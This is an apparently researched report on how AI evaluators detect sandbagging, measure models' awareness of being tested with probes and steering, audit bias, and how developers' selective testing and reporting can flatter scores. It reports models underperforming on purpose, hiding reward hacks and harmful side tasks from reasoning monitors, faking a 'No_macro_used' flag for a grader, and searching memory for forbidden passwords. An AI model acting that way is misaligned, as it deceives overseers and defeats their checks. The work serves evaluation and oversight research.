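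The probes did better on Cedar. Its deception scores were high on many tests, and the researchers later confirmed that the scores fell when they supplied the password. The team therefore had good evidence against Cedar, the one model it recommended for release, but didn't trust that evidence. The caution was reasonable, because Baobab's double negatives set off its probe and Oak's probe didn't work properly. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the false alarm disappeared when the researchers used a larger set.

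After the game, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders on the two sandbaggers. They found features related to errors and hedging, which might have helped. But in the honest model from which both were made, the most active feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, and an investigator could easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging.

### Why removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it

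In the second phase, the investigators repeatedly trained the suspect model on a stronger model's correct solution to a single test question. They kept the version that scored best on the test. One worked answer can't teach a model advanced science, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability.

This restored Cedar's full performance, and the team correctly changed its verdict. It also raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points when the researchers tried it after the game. During the game, the team ran out of time to train Oak on hacking tasks and trained it on reasoning and programming instead. They saw no improvement in hacking and lowered their estimate from 93% to 49%. Because they had trained on the wrong tasks, the extra access led them to replace a correct verdict with a wrong one.

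Honest models can have unused ability too, which makes it harder to detect models that are hiding theirs. A model might know the answer but misunderstand what the test requires, and one good example may be enough to fix that. Baobab improved by 10 points on the science test, and the trusted Llama model improved by 10 points on some of the reasoning questions. Keeping the best of several versions also exaggerates the gains, since some versions will score well by luck. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the moves in the example.

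Even for a sandbagging model, the improvement doesn't measure how much ability it was hiding. Oak's 35-point rise was much larger than the 13 points it gained from its password.

A company with a 60% threshold for safeguards needs to know whether a model can reach 60% when it does its best. Whether the model was sandbagging matters little for this purpose, because an honest model that reaches 60% after a little training needs the safeguards just as much. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Elicitation succeeds if no model is left underperforming, whereas detecting sandbagging also requires evaluators to work out why a score went up.

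Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers investigate training on the test's own tasks to remove sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that detection is still important, because a model that hides an ability might be deceptive in other ways. A company that removed sandbagging through training without first detecting it would miss that warning.

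### How far the game applies to real models

The game and an easier practice round involved only ten models and one team of investigators, too small a sample to estimate how often any method works. In the practice round, the team caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged no other models. All the sandbaggers came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The tests also had clear right answers, and a perfect demonstration would be much harder to write for a task like original research.

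The researchers had trained the sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about when to do it. A real sandbagger might have to, and its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. But it might also resist the training that worked so well here. Taylor and Bloom, who led the work, think their models probably didn't understand that they were sandbagging, which could make a deception probe less useful.

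Later work at the institute tested probes on models for which there was better evidence of deliberate lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) trained 13 models to keep secrets and checked that the models' written reasoning mentioned the secret. Some of the models deliberately did badly at maths questions in English. A standard deception probe was 85% accurate on models instructed to lie, but only 52% accurate on these models, where guessing would give 50%. The best probe reached 65%. A model that read the written reasoning reached 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

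Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI got much better results with larger probes. In *Telling FIBS*, they trained the probes on about 163,000 transcripts and let them read several layers at once. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, and only one of them was lying. The best probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. A behavioural test couldn't have separated those answers, because the text was the same. The larger probes' better results suggest that Cooney and colleagues' poor results came partly from their probes, but Hollinsworth and colleagues tested for hidden goals rather than hidden abilities.

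A probe for sandbagging needs to be tested on honest models that have also been fine-tuned. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) examined probes trained to tell a sandbagging model from its original version. These probes also flagged 99% of examples from honest fine-tuned models, so they had learned to detect fine-tuning rather than sandbagging.

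Behavioural detectors can have a similar flaw. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector for deception in a model's text in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. The detector had learned to recognise the models, so it caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and dishonest answers came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when they came from the same model.

A more promising behavioural method is to ask the same question in several different ways. *Same Question, Different Lies* explains that a model that can't do a task tends to make the same mistakes each time, but one that is pretending has to choose where to hold back each time, and its choices may be inconsistent. Lin and colleagues found that this method caught 67% of sandbagging with a false-alarm rate of 5%. That is respectable for a method that needs no access to the model's internals, though it still misses a third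 of cases.

### Reading a model and changing it

White-box access covers both reading a model's activations and fine-tuning it, and the institute's game shows why an evaluator should ask about these separately. Someone has to interpret a probe reading, and the investigators didn't believe a correct one about Cedar. If a small change to a model makes it solve problems it had been failing, the result needs much less interpretation, as long as the change didn't teach it the answers.

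The change doesn't have to be fine-tuning. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, edited the activations of eleven sandbagging models while they were running. Instead of adding a fixed amount of a direction v to the activations h, as in ordinary steering, they removed whatever amount of v was there and replaced it with the amount t found when the model was answering honestly:

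h → h − (h·v)v + tv

In one small model, the amount was −28 when the model was sandbagging and 68 when it was honest. Its accuracy stayed low until the researchers had raised the amount about 60% of the way to 68, and then rose steeply. Setting the amount to zero recovered only 26% of the hidden performance. An evaluator who tried a smaller change might therefore have concluded that the model wasn't hiding anything.

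With the full change, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest performance across the eleven models, about as much as fine-tuning. However, it needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, which an evaluator may not have if the model always underperforms on dangerous tasks.

Adding random noise to a model's weights is less reliable. It sometimes disrupts sandbagging, but Taylor and colleagues found that it could also improve models that weren't sandbagging, and it failed on all eleven of Le and colleagues' models.

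Fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities only under some conditions. In one of Soopal and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell from 4% to 1% after training on correct demonstrations that lacked the cue for sandbagging. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models that did not return to full performance under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself. Training on correct demonstrations did restore full performance, even when a smaller model wrote the demonstrations for a programming test. This is useful because evaluators won't always have a stronger model to write them, but they still need a way to check that the demonstrations are correct.

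An evaluator who wants to rule out hidden ability should therefore ask for permission to fine-tune the model on the same kinds of task as the test, with the same instructions and tools, and for enough time to do it. It would also help to have permission to read and edit activations, and examples of honest performance for comparison. None of this requires a copy of the weights. But according to the AI Security Institute, outside evaluators often don't get the access that its most promising methods require. Evaluators who can only send prompts can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

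## What inspection has added in assessments of real models

In the sandbagging game, the researchers could use each model's password to prove who was right. A company about to release a model has no equivalent, so its researchers can only check whether different kinds of evidence agree, or change the situation and see whether a measurement moves in the direction they expect.

The most detailed work of this kind concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Sometimes a model mentions in its answer or written reasoning that it suspects a test, and researchers use inspection to look for suspicions it doesn't mention.

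### Unstated awareness in Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested, using a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text descriptions. They ran the model on seven evaluations of its alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend, and nine of its capabilities. From each transcript they picked 50 random fragments of the model's own text and used the autoencoder to describe the activations at each one. Another model then judged whether any description referred to a test, and a single one was enough to count the whole transcript as showing awareness.

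One of these evaluations tests whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. For comparison, the researchers examined 50 ordinary coding sessions from inside Anthropic, and 2 of them (4%) counted as aware. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so it made sense for the descriptions to mention tests even though nobody was testing the model.

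The 5% line is very close to the 4% rate in the coding sessions, where 2 of 50 were positive. With so small a sample, the true rate for ordinary coding could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score of 6% on one evaluation would mean very little by itself.

Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure responded to three changes that should affect it:

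| What they changed | What happened to measured awareness |
|---|---|
| Used evaluations instead of ordinary coding sessions | It was higher on many of the evaluations |
| Steered the model towards or away from awareness of tests | It rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried |
| Rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic | It fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the differences could be noise |

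The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because steering adds a pattern associated with tests to the activations that the verbaliser then describes. The result shows that the verbaliser can detect the pattern when it is present, but not that the pattern occurs without steering.

The rewritten prompts avoid that problem. In one, an exam question about identifying a chemical became a message from someone who had just made the chemical in a lab and wanted help. But the grader counted descriptions such as "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as signs of awareness (GPQA is a well-known set of science questions). Removing the exam format would make such descriptions rarer even if the model had never considered whether anyone was testing it. Recognising an exam question is also quite different from suspecting a trap, and only the second seems likely to make a model hide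 bad behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure isn't calibrated, so a score of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. The score also depends on how many fragments they sample. Suppose each fragment's description has an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test. About 10% of transcripts would then count as aware with 10 fragments, 40% with 50, and 95% with 300 (1 − 0.99ⁿ for n fragments). The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

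It can also miss awareness that is obvious from the text. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did. One reason is that a random sample of 50 fragments from a long answer can easily miss a short remark. But even descriptions of fragments right next to the remark didn't mention a test, and the researchers don't know why.

### The figures for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5

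Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports using the same kind of tool on the company's automated audits, in which one model plays out scenarios with another. The researchers first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, then looked at the activations just before each of the model's replies.

| What they counted | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| Replies in audits, stated or unstated | 7.6% |
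| Conversations in audits, unstated only | 28.7% |
| Whole audits, unstated only | More than half |
| Replies in ordinary coding sessions, unstated only | About 0.3% |

Apollo Research's rates of 6.5% for signs in the activations and 0.8% for explicit remarks appear to be parts of the 7.6%. A rate of about 29% for the same model is also correct, but it counts conversations rather than replies, and a conversation with many replies has more chances to show a sign. The figure for whole audits is higher still because an audit can contain several conversations, and some audits end with a debrief that discusses the test openly. Comparing one model's rate per reply with another's rate per conversation could easily make the second model look several times more suspicious.

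A further 9.4% of replies were too ambiguous to classify, a larger share than Anthropic classified as aware. The company also tried a linear probe, but the probe's readings were noisy and only weakly related to the verbaliser's descriptions.

The low rate in coding sessions is reassuring, but those sessions are a poor match for the audits. In one audit, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused and discussed nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test, but the descriptions of its activations did mention one. Most people would also suspect a test in that situation. Anthropic acknowledges that the rate might also be higher in real use when more is at stake.

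Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 focused on comparing several measures of awareness instead of giving one overall rate. It used the verbaliser's descriptions, a combination of three probes, and a follow-up question that asked the model to rate the chance that the conversation had been a test. Outside evaluators could ask the follow-up question without access to the model's internals, but even an honest model might work out that it was in a test only when asked.

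All three measures distinguished audits from real coding sessions and were higher for more suspicious scenarios, but they were only weakly correlated with each other. Anthropic doesn't know whether the tools detect different aspects of awareness or whether some of them are unreliable.

Some of the audits were based on real coding sessions to make them more realistic. These audits scored about the same as genuine use on the probes, but markedly higher on the other two measures. A company that relied only on probes might have concluded that its tests were now realistic enough.

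Some tests may never be realistic enough. A scenario in which an AI finds instructions for escaping from its own computer is suspicious however carefully the evaluator writes it. If a model would also suspect a test when it really found such instructions, its suspicion during the test would matter less, because the test would match real life. Anthropic can't check this because it has no reliable collection of real transcripts with stakes that high.

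### What happened when researchers suppressed awareness

Measuring a model's awareness of being tested doesn't show whether that awareness changes its behaviour. To find out, Anthropic's researchers steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from three directions in its activations, related to being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They also tried directions that should be irrelevant, such as the difference between a train arriving and leaving.

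Steering Mythos Preview against awareness of being tested moderately increased misbehaviour in the audits. Most of the increase came from the model helping users who wanted to do harm. Steering had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even after steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it. If the steering worked as intended, recognising tests made the model behave somewhat better in the audits, but not completely differently.

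The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. The researchers used a push only a tenth as strong, to avoid damaging the model's output. Only one direction, the one for behaving differently when observed, clearly reduced stated awareness and increased misbehaviour. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorisation that the model couldn't verify and in bypassing steps that required approval. But some of the irrelevant directions changed the rate of misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so part of the effect may have come simply from disturbing the model.

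In the transcripts that changed most, Mythos 5 often noticed the problem in its written reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may do more to make the model act on a concern than to make it notice one. That would be worrying, because someone who read only the model's reasoning might think it was being careful.

Steering can also change more than the researcher intends. According to Anthropic, Aranguri and Bloom found that one of the directions in these experiments may also affect how friendly and conversational a model is. In a coding session that Anthropic studied, Mythos Preview had searched a computer's memory for passwords it wasn't supposed to have. Steering either towards or away from a feature for unsafe code made it search less. It refused the task as unsafe when steered one way, and when steered the other way, the idea of searching didn't come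 up and it used ordinary methods. A researcher who tried only one of the two could have drawn the wrong conclusion from a clear result.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview uses the steering results to help justify the company's view that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have undermined its assessment. However, Anthropic relied mainly on records of real use inside the company, where there was no test to recognise, and relied on steering more for extreme situations, which rarely come up in ordinary work. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that steering would reveal a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real. It also didn't use steering in its most realistic audits.

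The same document describes a failure that better steering might not have prevented. Researchers trained a model to put bugs in code only after it had worked through several sessions that shared a memory file. The company's alignment audit never produced that situation and missed the behaviour, although a separate system for monitoring the model's actions detected it. Inspection shares this weakness with behavioural testing, because evaluators can only read activations for the inputs they try.

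### Written reasoning as a third source

A model's written reasoning can be a third source of evidence, besides its answers and its activations, because it often reveals a plan before the model acts on it. But training can change this reasoning without changing how the model behaves.

The clearest evidence of this comes from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). It describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which penalties for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less common, but features of the solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

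Suppose that the model hacked 1,000 tasks at the start, and that the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features. The numbers would change like this:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

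In a similar run where the penalties no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalties probably caused the change. This was only one small run, so the percentages may be very different for a large model.

Anthropic has had a related problem with Mythos Preview. It reports that it inadvertently influenced the model's reasoning during training, and it has also found that the model is better than its predecessors at leaving things out of that reasoning. In one test, researchers told models to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4.6 had more room to reason, it nearly always mentioned the side task, and the monitor caught it. Mythos Preview tended to keep its reasoning on the main task, and it completed the side task undetected about 4% to 5% of the time, a low rate but the highest of any model Anthropic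 had tested.

Reading a model's activations could help in cases like these. During training, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used macros anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its work. Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but the verbaliser's descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to one and described the line as a trick. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count this as evidence of unstated reasoning about how the model would be graded.

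The researchers measured how often this happened during the training of a version of Mythos 5. An automated monitor that read the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer cases than the verbaliser did. By both measures, such cases became more common as training went on in the exercises where a model could most easily exploit its grader. Most of the verbaliser's cases were harmless, because the descriptions only mentioned that a grader existed. Linear probes supported these results, but sparse autoencoders couldn't measure the behaviour. Anthropic suspects that the concept was too complicated for the features the autoencoders had learned.

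Anthropic reports that it has never used its probe scores directly as a training signal. Training on those scores could have taught the model to hide things in its activations too.

### What outsiders have found in open models

Researchers outside the companies can do similar experiments on models with public weights. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used steering to test for bias in simulated decisions about loans, criminal trials, university admissions and medical diagnoses.

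In a typical behavioural test for bias, an auditor changes "male" to "female" in a loan application and compares the model's answers. Cyberey and colleagues instead left the applicant's sex out of the text and changed it inside the model. They found a direction in the activations that distinguished feminine from masculine language. As Le and colleagues did with sandbagging models, they replaced the amount of that direction in the activations with a chosen amount, here called λ, between −1 and 1. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

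output ≈ a + Sλ

The output might be the probability that the model calls the applicant a bad credit risk. The slope S shows how strongly that probability depends on the model's internal representation of gender, and is zero if there is no dependence. They did the same for race.

| Decision | Behavioural test | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B rates credit risk | Under 1 point between women and men | 5 points, against men |
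| Saul-7B, a legal model, decides whether to convict | Under 3 points between speakers of two dialects | About 20 points, against black defendants |
| Most models decide on admissions and diagnoses | Under 1 point | Similarly low |

The last row shows that steering doesn't find bias everywhere. The other two rows are less clear than they look, because the behavioural test measures the gap between two groups while steering measures a slope, so the numbers aren't on quite the same scale. The result for Saul-7B also fell from about 20 points to under 5 when the researchers derived the direction for race from a different set of texts.

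The behavioural results were even less stable. When the researchers stated the defendant's race instead of implying it through dialect, Saul-7B was almost 15 points less likely to convict black defendants. Depending on the wording, a behavioural audit could have found a slight bias against black defendants or a large one in their favour. The steering results at least agreed on the direction of any substantial bias.

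Cyberey and colleagues also tried inputs with stronger indirect clues about gender, and the behavioural results moved towards the steering results. This is good evidence that steering had detected a real risk. An auditor without access to the internals could also have found the bias with those inputs, but would have needed some reason to try them.

Other outside work compares models' internal and stated awareness of tests. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) gave 11 open models 400 items, half from evaluations and half from real use. He asked each model to classify the items, and separately used a probe on its activations to tell the two kinds apart. He scored the probe by how often it would rank a random evaluation item above a random item from real use. Guessing would score about 50%, both for the models' answers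 and for the probe.

| Model | Correct when asked | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 51% | 59% |

The probes generally did better than the models' own answers, which suggests that asking a model whether it recognises a test can miss information in its activations. But the size of the gap varied greatly, and for the smallest Gemma model there was no gap. Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions, so it may simply have had trouble following instructions. Manek also reported the probe's score at whichever layer gave the best result, which inflates the score. Awareness didn't increase steadily with size in these models, so a larger model doesn't necessarily recognise tests more easily. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, though.

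### What the findings changed

Inspection has helped developers find the causes of some faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned that language long before the model began to answer, often before anything in the prompt could explain the mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left untranslated by mistake, and when they searched for such examples, they found them. This is the most convincing success on a real model, because nobody had planted the fault and the researchers could check their explanation against the training data.

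Anthropic has also used inspection to monitor training. For Mythos Preview, it flagged transcripts in which features for concepts such as deception were unusually active. In one, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the exercise had left it without the tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature related to guilt was active as it planned this. Rewarding this could teach the model to ignore restrictions, but a test that checked only the result would have missed the problem, because the emptied files were a valid solution. The company sometimes corrected training problems it found this way. For Mythos 5, it ran probes on every transcript for most of the later stages of training.

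When researchers steered a version of Mythos 5 away from thinking about graders, it became less likely to praise its own conduct or announce that it had followed instructions. This suggested that training had rewarded the model for impressing its grader. Anthropic did not change its training in direct response, because it considered the effects mostly superficial and saw no large increase in misbehaviour from this steering.

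Anthropic based its main release decisions on what the models could do, rather than on what inspection found inside them. It restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability, which the company had measured by giving it hacking tasks. It released the model behind Mythos 5 to the public as Fable 5, with filters for dangerous requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. It added those filters because of what the model could do for a user. For these releases, inspection mostly affected how much Anthropic trusted its behavioural tests.

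Outsiders can't repeat most of this work because they don't have the weights of Claude models, the tools that Anthropic trained on them or the private coding sessions it used for comparison. Several experiments also used early versions that differ from the released models. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are safe, although it has published results that don't help its case, such as the planted fault its audit missed and the weak agreement between its measures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and some trained autoencoders for open models. Outside researchers could use these to test how well the method works, but not to check what Anthropic found in Opus 4.6 or Mythos.

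## Evidence on selective testing and reporting by developers

A company's interest in the result can bias its tests even if everyone there is honest. Suppose its engineers run ten tests, and software bugs raise the score by 4 points on five of them and lower it by 4 points on the other five. The errors cancel out, so the average is right. But people are more likely to look for a bug when a score disappoints them, so the engineers find the five bugs that lowered scores and miss the rest. After they fix those five, the average is 2 points too high, even though every fix was correct.

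### Choices that can flatter a model

Other decisions about testing can go wrong in a similar way, though the direction of the error depends on the test. A company usually hopes for a high score in mathematics but a low one in weapons knowledge, where a high score might force it to add safeguards or delay a release.

| Decision | Tempting choice when a high score is welcome | Tempting choice when a low score is welcome |
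|---|---|---|
| Which tests to run | Those the model does well on | Those for risks the company can already handle |
| How hard to try | Weeks of work on prompts and tools | A few standard prompts |
| Which version to test | The one with the most computing power | The one with all its safeguards |
| When to stop | After a good result | After a clean result |
| What to publish | Scores that beat a rival's | A verdict without the scores |
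| How to word it | "State of the art" | "No meaningful increase in risk" |

All of these can have honest reasons. A company may skip a benchmark because every new model gets nearly full marks on it, or test the version with safeguards because that is the one customers will use. Someone who sees only the final report usually can't tell why the company made its choice.

Companies publish only a small share of the possible scores. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 versions of models on 148 benchmarks, which is 10.3% of the possible combinations. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, has scores for 64.2% of the possible combinations in its own data, which covers 605 versions but only 14 benchmarks. Many of the gaps have innocent explanations, since a benchmark may be newer than the model or test something the model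 isn't meant to do. To look for signs of strategic selection, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and from those they hadn't, and found no statistically significant difference. The division was crude, though, because a benchmark counted as reported if any of eight companies had reported it even once.

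There is better evidence that developers report scores from favourable settings. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tried a range of plausible prompts on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. For most models, the published score was above the median score across those prompts. The paper points out that this needn't be deliberate, because a developer may simply report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

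Agents also need a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the scaffold altered GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by up to 11%, and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. A company that puts much more work into the scaffold for its own model than into a rival's could easily report a lead that doesn't exist. If it put little work into the scaffold when testing whether its model could help build weapons, it could report a reassuringly low score for a model capable of much more.

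Scores can also depend on which version of a model is tested. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The version it later released scored around 10% when the research group Epoch AI tested it. BusinessGhana reports that the higher score probably came from a version with more computing power than the released one.

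A company that retests a model until it passes can turn a probable failure into a probable pass. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the company tries an ineffective fix after each failure and retests, running up to five tests in all, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The company could then truthfully report that the final version passed.

A model's score can depend heavily on the scoring rule. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) gives an extreme example from a cybersecurity benchmark with 1,000 questions. The scoring software could read only two of the answers from Google's Gemma 4, and both were correct. The model scores 100% if unreadable answers are excluded and 0.2% if they are counted as wrong.

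### The best of 27 variants

Reporting the best of many results has a more predictable effect. Suppose a company tests N equally good variants of a model, and random error scatters their scores around the true value μ with a standard deviation of σ. On average, the best score will be

μ + c × σ

where c depends on the number of variants. If the errors follow a bell curve, its values are:

| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
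|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The best of 27 scores is therefore about two standard deviations too high. A single variant has about a 2% chance of doing that well, but there is nearly an even chance that at least one of 27 will. On a test where the standard deviation is 3 points, the company would typically report 86% for a model whose true score is 80%. It could do this without faking anything, and might sincerely believe it had found the best variant.

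In 2025 a dispute arose over Chatbot Arena, then the most influential ranking of chatbots. Visitors to the site ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site turns the votes into scores. A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of the votes, ignoring ties. Developers could test unreleased variants under anonymous labels and didn't have to publish the results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Meta released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March.

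The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's variants, so outsiders don't know how much Meta gained from selective reporting. To show that a gain was possible, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two scores were within the expected statistical noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score exploits that noise. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

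Arena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had also run a simulation, and reported the gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena pointed out that they had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the size of the simulated gain. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points from Meta's 27 variants.

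Arena also argued that the error disappears as new votes come in. If a variant gains 22 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes and then receives 9,000 more, only about a tenth of the error remains. However, new votes don't remove the advantage a company gets from choosing between variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that luck alone would rarely produce. Arena considers it good if testing helps a company find its best model. That seems fair if the company then releases the model it tested, and if the answers that win votes are also the most useful ones.

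Llama 4 counts against this argument, because what its team reportedly did goes well beyond honest selection. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of Singh's colleagues worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had submitted its own models to Arena, while Arena was defending its own rules. Singh and colleagues said the policy on private testing was unstated. Arena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

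Arena has since changed its rules, but only partly in the way the critics wanted. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, developers may still test many variants privately and withdraw them. If a company later releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that offers a model on the site before its public release must confirm in writing that the public version is identical. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be permanent and public, and for a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time. On its own, a limit of three would still leave the best variant's score 0.85 standard deviations too high, more than 40% of the inflation from choosing the best of 27.

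The same arithmetic applies if a company tests ten late versions of a model for deception and releases the one with the fewest failures. That version's low failure rate is partly luck, so the company should test it again on new material and report that result. Readers can also ask whether a model's lead on a leaderboard is too small to mean much. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) checks whether hidden selection could explain published leads, but does not claim that any company engaged in it.

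### What companies disclose

Outsiders cannot count the tests a company chose not to publish, so researchers have studied the reports that companies did publish. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from outsiders. They scored each source from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about each of seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

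Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found the documents. They searched for outside papers on each subject, so a paper about bias was included because it covered bias, whereas a company's report got a zero for every subject it left out. They also scored each source by how much detail it gave, which doesn't show whether the evaluation was any good.

The trends over time are more convincing because they compare companies with their own earlier reports. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest one in the study. Reporting of environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although companies had already shown that they could report them. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing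 about it to avoid looking bad. Another said companies often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation.

Companies' failure to report results matters in these cases because outsiders can't measure the electricity used to train a model, although they can test a released model for bias. However, the study provides little evidence about how companies report the most dangerous abilities. It excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute because they mostly cover other subjects, such as biological weapons.

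Readers also need to know how a company got its scores. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 100,000 results from public sources for *Evaluation Cards*. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, they had results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries included only 16.6% of them, though some settings may appear in system cards without having reached the database. None of the 635 benchmarks had a link to a plan registered before testing. Such a plan would have let readers check whether anyone changed the tests or stopped early.

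Reports on open models have similar gaps. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 such reports and found that 22 copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, which may have used different settings. Only eight included any third-party evaluation.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' wider safety practices. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The grades below run from A+ to F. The last column covers dangerous-capability tests, the effort companies put into them, and testing by outsiders.

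| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

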